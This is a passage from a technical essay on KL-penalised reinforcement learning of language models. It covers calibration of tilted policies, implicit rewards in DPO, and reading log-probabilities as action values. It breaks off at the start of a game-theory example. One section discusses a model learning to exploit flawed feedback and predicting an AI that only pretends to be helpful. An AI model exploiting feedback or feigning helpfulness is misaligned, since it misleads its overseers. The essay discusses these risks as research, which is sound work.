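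They want a full distribution partly because it lets people measure a model's uncertainty, and they cite evidence that larger models' probabilities are well calibrated. Whether a tilted model stays calibrated depends on what the reward measures. If the reward is for avoiding swear words, it depends only on the text. The tilt then removes probability from texts with swear words and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A very small β does no harm here, and as β approaches zero, the result approaches the original model's exact distribution conditional on the text containing no swear words.

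### When the model does not know the reward

The washing machine with the fault code is different because the reward depends on a fact that the prompt doesn't reveal. Suppose the reference model again matches the true chances of 0.5 for the belt, 0.3 for the wire and 0.2 for the sensor, and a mechanic has confirmed that one particular machine had a worn belt. For that machine, the reward is 1 for "belt" and 0 for the other two answers. At β = 1, the tilt raises the probability of "belt" from 0.5 to 0.73, which is sensible given what the mechanic found in that machine.

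No such information is available for a new machine. The network must give the same output for every machine with this code, so training can only optimise the average objective over all of them. Expected reward is linear in the rewards, so only each answer's average reward matters. The best policy therefore tilts the reference model by expected rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1 the three products are $0.5e^{0.5}=0.824$, $0.3e^{0.3}=0.405$ and $0.2e^{0.2}=0.244$. Dividing each by their sum of 1.474 gives the second row of the table.

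| Policy | Belt | Wire | Sensor | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.380 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.395 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.480 |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 | <0.01 | 0.498 |

So a calibrated model becomes overconfident even when training reaches exactly the optimum that the penalty defines. The repair records count twice, once in the reference probabilities and again in the expected rewards, which carry the same information. A forecaster who had learned nothing new about the machine would have stayed at 0.5. (A model that started out underconfident, at 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, would land on the true chances at β = 1, but that would be luck.)

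The penalty does little to prevent this because it is smaller than the gain in reward. The optimum at β = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.40 from the reference model, so the penalty is 0.04, while expected reward rises by 0.10. The penalty is also a total over the whole response, so a long answer can stay close to the reference model in nearly all of its wording while the probability of the one word that names the fault changes this much.

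When a question has only two possible answers, the distortion follows a simple formula. If a calibrated reference model gives the likelier answer probability $p$, its probability $p^*$ at the optimum satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.1 this turns 0.55 into 0.77, 0.60 into 0.92 and 0.80 into 0.9994. The order stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the calibration error becomes large. At least in this ideal case, anyone who knew β and knew that the run had reached its optimum could still recover the calibrated forecast by solving the equation for $p$.

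The overconfidence remains even when the reward is a proper log-likelihood. Suppose a grader scores each answer with the logarithm of its chance of being right, and β = 1. The tilt then squares the reference model's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rescaling gives 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. These are the probabilities of each guess given that the guess was right. If the reference model guesses the fault in many machines by sampling from its probabilities, and someone keeps only the right guesses, 65.8% of those kept will be "belt". The chance of a worn belt in the next machine is still 0.5. For this reward to produce 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reference model would have to start with equal probabilities, so that the repair records affected the result only through the reward.

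The ordinary reward of 1 or 0 doesn't give this conditional distribution either, because no single β produces all of its ratios. β must be about 0.39 to match the ratio of "belt" to "wire", but about 0.33 to match the ratio of "belt" to "sensor".

### What β means in practice

The Bayesian reading requires $e^{r/\beta}$ to be the probability of some evidence, so it can't exceed 1. Korbak and colleagues therefore assume that the reward is never positive. This is easy to arrange for a bounded reward, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves π* unchanged. For example, rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones can become 0 and −1. A wrong answer then has a likelihood of 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.000045 at β = 0.1, compared with 1 for a right answer.

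Giving those numbers a meaning is harder. Suppose a checking program passes every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty. Someone who learned only that an answer had passed should weight a wrong answer by 0.05, which corresponds to β = 1/ln 20, or about 0.33. Developers rarely choose β this way. Lambert says the first project to apply RLHF to language models picked a target KL distance from the reference model and let a controller adjust β, by up to 2% at a time, until the policy stayed near that target. Different runs therefore ended up equally far from the reference model. In Bayesian terms, the developers decided how far the posterior should move before looking at how strong the evidence was.

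Later recipes mostly use a small fixed β or none at all. For example, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 when training on the GSM8K word problems. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy at this β multiplies the original model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$. It hardly differs from an optimal policy without a penalty, except that it preserves the original model's relative probabilities among answers with equal reward. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so the effective strength of the same β varies by prompt.

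### Moving references and missing penalties

Even a well-chosen β predicts the final policy only if training gets close to the optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers indirect evidence that real runs often don't. It compares a schedule that replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round with one that keeps the original reference but lowers β to β/2, β/3 and so on. If every round converged, both schedules would lead to the same optimum. In the experiments, replacing the reference worked better. The paper attributes this to the penalty keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous round.

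Resetting the reference model also changes what the penalty preserves. A round trained to convergence multiplies the probabilities it started with by $e^{r/\beta}$, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one at β = 0.1. The fault-code model would go from 0.50 to 0.56 in the first round and reach 0.91 after the tenth, although no single round would move it far. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which takes its reward from features inside a network, uses a penalty of 0.02 and replaces the reference model every 192 steps. In its 360-step run, the penalty pulled towards the original model for the first 192 steps and towards a partly trained model after that.

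Some penalties don't measure distance from the original model. In *Target Policy Optimization*'s controlled experiments, the networks were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the recent snapshot that had generated the samples. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end, and its error rose during training. The penalty helped keep training stable, but there was no pretrained predictor for it to preserve.

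Many of the newest recipes have dropped the penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5 removes it to speed up learning, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. (Both are families of large open models from Chinese developers.) His group tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. Lambert explains that agents now take twenty or more turns per task, and that the main source of instability is the gap between the model being updated and the copy that produced the samples. Developers have shifted their effort to limiting that gap.

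*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compared training with and without the penalty and found no noticeable effect on the training dynamics. However, its plots show success rates, and two policies with the same success rate can assign very different probabilities to their answers.

A policy trained without the penalty can still stay close to the original model. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original in KL. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the tilted distribution reasonably describes training without an explicit penalty, because runs start at the original model and rarely converge.

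This is exactly right in one ideal case. In the update that Huang and colleagues analyse, each step multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where η is the step size, and then rescales. After $n$ steps from the reference model, the policy is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(nη). Stopping such a run early therefore amounts to choosing a β, which depends only on the step size and the number of steps. Ordinary gradient steps on the logits do not follow this path, as the widening gap between "11" and "13" showed. So a model trained without a penalty may plausibly stay close to the original, but its probabilities need not have the tilted form.

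### Whether a model should stay a conditional of the original predictor

Researchers also disagree about whether preserving the original distribution is desirable. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, objected in a 2022 comment on a blog version of the paper by Korbak and colleagues. He argued that the best action is usually not random, and that a model should pick the output that looks best given its beliefs, which often means converging to a policy with no randomness. If someone needs ten different attempts at a problem, he suggested, the model should be rewarded for an attempt that works when the earlier ones have failed. Staying close to web text seemed to him more of a hack than a principle, and he valued the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

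Christiano's advice gives the right action in the washing machine example, because a mechanic with room in the van for one spare part should bring a belt. But he assumes that the model's beliefs exist outside the probabilities of its answers. A policy that always says "belt" could still represent the 50% chance internally or write it out when asked, though nobody could infer it from the probability of the word "belt".

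Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that it matters a great deal for RLHF to produce some conditional of the original model. He doubted that people will ever be able to give good feedback on whether a model is telling the truth about hard questions. If the feedback is bad, a model that fully optimises it will learn to exploit the mistakes, and staying near existing data offers some protection. He added that staying close to the data is principled if the goal is to predict the world well, because the penalty lets one treat the feedback as choosing what to condition a predictor on. Korbak argued in the same discussion that a Bayesian shouldn't trust the reward model blindly, and that with a prior from human text, the reward model only has to be accurate on text that resembles human writing.

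*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this into a proposal for using advanced language models safely. It treats a pretrained model as predicting what a set of "cameras" would show, where the cameras are the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt conditions the model on some text having appeared, while fine-tuning with a KL penalty can condition it on something less specific, such as an image that contains a cat. A user could then ask for the likely results of a long research project instead of training an agent to pursue a goal. The proposal depends on the model still being a predictor after fine-tuning, and on knowing what it predicts.

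Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to doubt both. A model rewarded for helpfulness might predict a helpful AI or one pretending to be helpful, and both earn the same reward. Even in the best case, the model conditions on observations, so it can predict that a camera will show a diamond in the vault when the diamond isn't there. To get closer to the Bayesian ideal, they suggest having people estimate the probability that a response has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. They also note that trained models lose variety in ways the exact posterior would not, and they are unsure whether prediction is the best way to understand a model after RLHF.

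Their suggestion about logarithms would make the tilt a true conditional distribution, but for the fault code that distribution would still give "belt" a probability of 0.658. A model can be a faithful conditional of a calibrated predictor and still be overconfident if someone reads its answer probabilities as the chances of the faults. Getting the right forecast from such a model would require conditioning only on facts about the machine, such as the mechanic's notes, and not on whether the answer earned a reward.

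*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* also challenges the safety argument for the penalty. It argues that a KL constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. The tilt formula shows how weak the constraint can be. Suppose the reference model gives some undesirable response one time in a thousand. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.69 over all other responses raises its probability to one half.

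## Log-probabilities as action values and implicit rewards

The tilted optimum under a KL penalty is defined over whole responses. But a language model chooses one token at a time, and most tokens earn no reward when the model writes them. Deriving the optimum token by token shows how a token's probability depends on later reward. It also suggests that an estimate of reward is better sought by comparing the trained model's probabilities with the reference model's, because the trained model's probabilities alone reflect both the estimate and the reference model's probabilities.

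### The value of a partial text

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats text generation as a sequence of token choices. The state $s$ is the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and $s'$ is the text with that token appended. The reward $r(s,a)$ is usually zero until the last token.

Let $V(s)$ be the most that any policy can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, counting future rewards minus future KL penalties. After the last token nothing more can happen, so $V$ is zero there, and one can work backwards. Choosing token $a$ brings $r(s,a)$ now and $V(s')$ later, so the policy has to maximise

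$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+V(s')-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

This is the whole-response problem again, with $r(s,a)+V(s')$ in place of the reward, so the solution is again a tilted reference model:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s))/\beta}$$

$$V(s)=\beta\ln\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s'))/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives

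$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

A token in the middle of a text receives no reward itself, so the right-hand side is just the change in value. If the token does not change the value, it keeps the probability it had under the reference model.

The soft Q-value collects everything that depends on the token, $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+V(s')$. The optimal policy is then

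$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

This is a softmax with logits $Q/\beta$, so the logits of an optimal policy are its action values, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. But this $Q$ includes the reference model's log-probability, so a token can have a high $Q$ because it leads to reward or because the reference model gives it a high probability. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) leaves the reference term out of $Q$. With that definition, $Q-V$ is the token's advantage, and $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals the exponential of the advantage divided by $\beta$.

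A policy can be learned by adjusting it directly with the policy gradient, or by fitting action values by squared error and deriving the policy from them. Schulman and colleagues' main result relates these two methods before training reaches the optimum. They prove that, with a KL penalty, the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of the policy gradient plus a term that fits $V$. On Atari video games, a Q-learning method that they built on this result closely matched the learning curves of A3C, a standard policy gradient method. Penalised policy training can therefore count as fitting action values, but it doesn't necessarily fit them well. Q-learning itself can produce good policies while its value estimates are very inaccurate, which is the puzzle that prompted the paper.

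### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, learns from the same human choices as RLHF but does without the separate reward model. Both methods assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers response $w$ to response $l$ is

$$P(w\succ l)=\sigma\big(r(w)-r(l)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

When one adds up the log-ratio identity over all the tokens of a response $y$, the intermediate values cancel and leave $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+V(s_0)$. The last term depends only on the prompt $s_0$, so it drops out of the difference between two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts the model being trained in the place of $\pi^*$ and minimises

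$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\Big)$$

In DPO, the quantity $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. The loss is the logarithmic score of a forecast that an annotator will prefer one response to another. DPO therefore trains a probability with a predictive meaning, but computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under $\pi$ and under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With β = 0.1, a 90% forecast requires implicit rewards that differ by ln 9, or 2.2, so the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has to change from its value under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. If each response has 100 tokens, it is enough to change each token's probability by a factor of about 1.12, up in the preferred response and down in the other.

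The probability of a good response can fall while its rank improves. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implicit reward equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often prepare the reference model by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses, so the probability of those responses has to fall on average. Rafailov and colleagues observed this when training a model to summarise Reddit posts. The implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both declined while the gap between them grew. When they skipped the preliminary fine-tuning, the implicit rewards showed little trend.

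Rafailov and colleagues also looked at individual tokens. In one post, someone who had named a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit reward, computed token by token, singled out both errors and hardly changed for the other words, although the model had been trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. In other posts it singled out "busted knee" and "iPhone". These are a few examples from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the researchers call the evidence qualitative.

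A second experiment used beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. By the identity, β times the log-probability of a partial text under the optimal policy equals the reward so far, plus the value still to come, plus β times the reference model's log-probability, up to a constant for the prompt. Searching for probable text should therefore find high-reward text that stays close to the reference. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the human-preferred ones on 256 prompts. Keeping five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary decoding, but with more beams the summaries became extremely long and the win rate dropped. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the drop to over-optimisation of a learned reward, which fits the results. If they are right, the highest log-probabilities are the least reliable signs of quality.

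### A reward for being right

The case closest to a degree of belief is a reward of 1 for a right text and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose first that the finished text settles which it is, as in a mathematics problem. Let $p$ be the chance that the reference model, continuing from state $s$, would finish with a right text. Substituting the formula for $V$ into itself until the end of the text leaves an average over the reference model's completions:

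$$V(s)=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\big]$$

Here $R$ is the final reward. A share $p$ of the completions contributes $e^{1/\beta}$ and the rest contribute 1, so

$$V(s)=\beta\ln\big(1+p(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big)$$

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same formula for any two reward values and notes that an estimate of the success rate is enough to compute it.

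| Reference model's chance of success | $V$ at β = 1 | $V$ at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The value rises with the chance of success but isn't equal to it. At β = 0.1, for example, the value is 0.77 when the reference model would succeed only once in ten attempts. When β is small, the optimal policy can steer towards rare successes with little penalty, and $V$ measures what that policy can achieve. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of value always lies between the reference model's average reward, which it approaches for very large β, and the best possible reward, which it approaches as β goes to zero. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) points out that as β goes to zero, the calculation becomes ordinary dynamic programming over the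 tokens that the reference model can produce.

Changes in value are easier to interpret. Suppose a token raises the reference model's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. The optimal policy multiplies that token's probability by

$$\frac{1+0.9\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}{1+0.5\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

This is 1.37 at β = 1 and 1.80 at β = 0.1. The second number is almost exactly 0.9/0.5, the factor by which Bayes' rule raises the token's probability given that the text turned out right. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) starts from this Bayesian reading and uses rewards of 0 and −1, so that the value is β times the log-probability of a "success" event.

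The ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference model's can reflect a success estimate that isn't visible in the optimal policy's probability alone. Suppose a solution can continue with "expand" or "factor". The reference model writes "expand" 80% of the time and then succeeds in 40% of cases. It writes "factor" 20% of the time and then succeeds in 90%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives "expand" a probability of 0.64 and "factor" 0.36, so "expand" looks like the better choice from these probabilities alone. But the ratios to the reference probabilities are 0.80 for "expand" and 1.80 for "factor". Dividing the second by the first gives 2.25, which equals the success rate of "factor" divided by that of "expand" (90% / 40%).

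The ratio measures how promising a step would have been for the reference model (the model before training), not the trained model's chance of finishing correctly. The optimal policy in the example succeeds over 99.9% of the time after either word, because it also chooses all the later tokens well.

The formula with $p$ does not apply to uncertainty about the world. In the fault-code example, no choice of later tokens can change which part of the washing machine is broken, so only each answer's average reward matters. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy puts 0.91 on "belt", as before, but we can still recover the true chances from the log-ratios. β times the log-ratio is 0.06 for "belt", −0.14 for "wire" and −0.24 for "sensor", and by the identity each of these equals the answer's chance minus $V$. Since the three chances must add up to one, $V$ is 0.44, and adding it to each value gives the true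 chances of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

Comparing the two models therefore still recovers the correct forecast, even though the trained model's own output is badly overconfident. This would work equally well if the reference model had started with the wrong probabilities, because the ratio divides them out. It requires the value of β, access to both models, a list of the possible answers, and a training run that reached the optimum.

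### Every model is optimal for some reward

The last of these conditions matters most, because a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, as Rafailov and colleagues observe. For any model π, we can give each token the reward $r(s,a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$. The sum inside the formula for $V$ is then the sum of π's probabilities, which is 1, so $V$ is zero everywhere and the optimal policy is π itself. This holds even for a network with random weights. Calling a model's logits Q-values therefore implies nothing about its training unless someone specifies the reward independently of the model, for example as whether the code passes its tests.

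Yuan and colleagues score a text by β times its log-ratio between two models, and prove that the score of a partial text is exactly the soft value of the scores of its completions. This result also holds for any two language models, however they were trained, because the probability of a partial text is the sum of the probabilities of its completions. The log-ratio therefore gives a value function for whatever it measures, but only experiments can show whether it measures correctness.

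Logits are also ambiguous as Q-values, because adding a constant to all of them at one point in a text shifts every Q-value there without changing any probability. One can still compare the values of two tokens at the same point, but comparing values at different points requires fixing the constant, which the probabilities don't determine. The log-ratio doesn't have this ambiguity, but it gives only changes in value, so one needs at least one known value to recover the values themselves.

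Real training runs also end before the policy reaches the optimum, so even the ranking of the answers can be wrong. When the fault-code policy started with a probability of only 0.01 on "belt", early training favoured "wire". Reading the change in log-probability as a value would then suggest that the wire was the most likely fault. Many recent recipes also have no KL penalty, and so no β to multiply by, which means the values would have no scale even if the ranking were correct.

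### How well learned ratios judge a text

Training a log-ratio specifically to score reasoning tests whether it can track a reward chosen in advance. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained a copy of that model so that its log-ratio separated right solutions from wrong ones. They used the ratio to score the individual steps of new solutions and to pick the best of up to 64 attempts. This method picked better solutions than Math-Shepherd, which uses about 39 times as much computation to estimate each step's value by sampling many completions from it.

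Among the training losses tried in the experiment, only the one that produced the worst scorer improved the model's own solutions, so a model that scored solutions well was not necessarily better at producing them. If the starting model had already undergone preference training, the researchers could drop the reference model and rank solutions by log-probability alone with little or no loss of accuracy, so the theoretical case for the ratio doesn't always make a practical difference.

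Scores for single steps are less reliable than scores for whole solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the step scores "weakly identified". Training constrains only the sum of the token scores over a complete text, and many ways of dividing that sum among the tokens fit equally well. Correct sums for every possible text would determine the token scores, but training covers only a few continuations of any partial solution. A step can therefore score well because of its formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

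Gao and colleagues measured this using a small Qwen3 model on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in worked solutions. Token scores from DPO had an average F1 of 27.8 out of 100, and those from the method of Yuan and colleagues had 25.4. Training the log-ratio at every point in the text to predict whether the solution would eventually succeed raised the F1 to 39.1. The gap was much smaller for picking the best of several complete solutions, where the three methods had accuracies of 25.1%, 26.3% and 28.1%, respectively. The apparent credit assignment in the Reddit summaries may therefore depend on errors as obvious as a $250,000 entry-level salary.

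In an idealised version of the training, the improved score would be a probability of success. But Gao and colleagues add a margin that pushes the scores of successful and failed solutions apart, so they call it a score rather than a calibrated probability. They also point out that the chance of success from a given point depends on which policy continues the text, so it changes as the policy improves, and they have to keep retraining the scorer on fresh samples.

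*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with explicit reward models. An explicit model uses the same network to compute a score from its hidden representation of the whole response, the vector from which the network would otherwise compute the next token's logits. Both kinds can learn from the same pairs of responses with the same loss. Earlier studies had found that implicit rewards generalise worse, and a popular explanation was that they are harder to learn, since raising the implicit reward of a correct response also means making the model more likely to write it.

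To test this explanation, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. They trained the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on pairs consisting of a valid cycle and an invalid ordering of the vertices. On new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle in 99.3% of pairs, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%. The same network produced no correct cycles when asked to generate them, even for graphs in its training data.

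A theorem in the paper explains how this can happen. The implicit reward can put every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ without the total probability of correct responses growing by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct cycle once in a billion attempts, the trained model's implicit reward can rank all responses correctly while the model itself succeeds only once in 45,000 attempts. Correct responses are improbable under both models, and only the ratio of the two models' probabilities shows that the trained model can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

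Razin and colleagues did find that implicit rewards generalize poorly to new wording. They took statements from a personality questionnaire and wrote four responses that agreed with them and four that disagreed, then trained both kinds of reward to score agreement higher. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

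This happens because the softmax makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. Training that makes "yes" more likely at some point can therefore make "sure" less likely at the same point. An explicit score doesn't have this constraint, and it transfers to a paraphrase if the network represents the two wordings similarly. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed hidden representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward has exactly 50% accuracy on tokens that did not appear in training, however good the representations are.

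The pattern persisted in more realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained the rewards on either UltraFeedback, which contains general chat preferences, or RewardMATH, which contains mathematics solutions. For the chat-trained rewards, the "reworded" row in the table averages results over paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. For the mathematics-trained rewards, it gives results on another set of mathematics problems with differently written solutions.

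| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did better in the third row, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. They did rule out two other explanations for the general gap, which remained when they dropped the reference model from the implicit reward and also when they let the explicit model use the representations of intermediate tokens.

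The paraphrase result counts more against reading the log-ratio as a degree of belief than the modest averages do, because a degree of belief should attach to a claim and stay the same when the claim is reworded. The explicit models started from the same networks and learned from the same pairs, so the hidden representations contained the information needed to handle the paraphrases, but the log-ratio did not preserve it.

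### Claims about supervised and pretrained logits

Several papers extend the Q-value reading to models that have had no reward training. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that during fine-tuning the logits are the Q-values of a reward the model implicitly learns, plus an unknown constant at each state. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), other researchers have proved a version of this result for ordinary pretraining, assuming that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations.

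Under that assumption, writers choose each token with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$. In the coin example, "heads" appears in 75% of the texts, so its Q-value must exceed that of "tails" by β ln 3, or about 1.1β. One can call this difference a preference for "heads", but it only restates the frequency. If the writers were just reporting tosses they had seen, they were not pursuing "heads".

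Wang and colleagues offer some evidence. They fine-tuned Llama-3 on four separate parts of a chat dataset, and also tested Llama-3-instruct and Zephyr. For each step in a set of mathematics solutions, they computed the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which should equal the state's value if the logits are Q-values. The models ranked the steps similarly, with correlations close to 1 among the four fine-tuned models and positive correlations between the other pairs. Wang and colleagues call this support indirect, and it is weak. Models with a common origin could rank steps similarly because of how predictable the text is, or because of some quirk of punctuation, even if none of them tracks whether a step is good. The experiment compares the models only with each other, not with the correctness of the solutions. The free constant also leaves the logarithm undetermined, so Wang and colleagues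 have to assume that the constant varies less between states than the value does.

Using such logits as a reward can favor text that is likely rather than good. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, assume that a pretrained model's logits are soft Q-values, but they concede that the resulting reward mainly measures statistical likelihood and not whether the reasoning is sound. They call this "mimetic bias" and add a correction based on agreement among solutions that reached the right answer. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) rewards a model for text to which another model, fine-tuned on good writing in some field, assigns high probability. The paper identifies a "triviality bias" in this reward and corrects for it. The bias arises because bland, predictable sentences have the highest probabilities.

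Changing the loss can make supervised training produce action values in a more substantial sense. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) weights the cross-entropy loss for each recorded action by an estimate of the reward that follows it, and gives the remaining weight to other outputs, or to a single dummy output in the simplest version. In that version, the loss is lowest when an action's probability equals its frequency in the data times its value. Suppose technicians who see only the fault code guess "belt" 40% of the time, "wire" 40% and "sensor" 20%. A guess of "belt" is right 50% of the time, "wire" 30% and "sensor" 20%. The weighted loss leads to probabilities of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04, with 0.64 on the dummy output. Dividing the first three by the frequencies of the guesses gives back the values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ordinary cross-entropy training on the same guesses would give 0.4, 0.4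 and 0.2, regardless of how often each guess was right.

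## What randomness in a trained policy can represent

Many different training set-ups can produce a policy that outputs A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In several of them nothing is uncertain, so the 0.7 does not necessarily represent 70% confidence in A.

### Randomness left over from training

Developers often reward a policy for its entropy so that it keeps trying different actions. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, note that this bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. Suppose the bonus has strength β = 0.1 and action A earns 0.085 more reward than action B. The policy will settle on choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, even if the rewards are fixed and known, so that A is certainly better. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*,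 observe that many papers train a policy with such a bonus and then evaluate a version with the randomness removed, which suggests that the researchers did not want the randomness itself.

When the reference model is a language model, its probabilities also matter. If A and B earn the same reward, 0.7 and 0.3 may just be the reference model's proportions. A can also remain more probable when B earns more reward. For example, if the reference model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, and B earns 0.135 more, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still gives A 0.7.

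*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how easily the proportions inherited from the base model can be lost. In its toy example, a base model gives three correct outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones 0.25 each. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 on the correct outputs, which preserves their proportions in the base model while removing the wrong outputs. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Suppose the choice is between a policy that is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the proportions, and one that is correct 98% of the time but puts 0.88 on a single output. The second policy scores higher once β is below about 0.06.

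Without a penalty, the split between equally good answers depends on where training started and how long it ran, as it did for the primes "11" and "13". Both primes are certainly correct, so neither probability measures doubt. An entropy bonus doesn't reliably even out the split. When Sinha and colleagues used one on a grid with four equally rewarding regions, most of the probability still ended up on one region.

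A policy can also give A a probability of 0.7 because training stopped there. If A always earns 1 and B always earns 0, the optimum puts probability 1 on A, but plain gradient steps approach it slowly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the shortfall in reward shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps. In this two-action case, reducing the probability of B from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the total number of steps by nine. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs harder problems, with only three actions, in which the number of steps needed grows exponentially even when the gradients are exact. A policy that started at 0.9 on A when B was the right answer would also pass through 0.7 as the probability of A fell.

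Anyone who estimates the probabilities by counting outputs has to know the sampling temperature. A network that assigns A a probability of 0.84 and is sampled at a temperature of 2 produces A about 70% of the time, and so does a network that assigns A a probability of 0.60 and is sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

### Mixed strategies

Choosing at random can be the best way to play against an opponent who can exploit predictable choices. Game theorists call a random choice with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy. In the game below, the policy chooses A or B while an opponent chooses Top or Bottom, and neither sees the other's choice.

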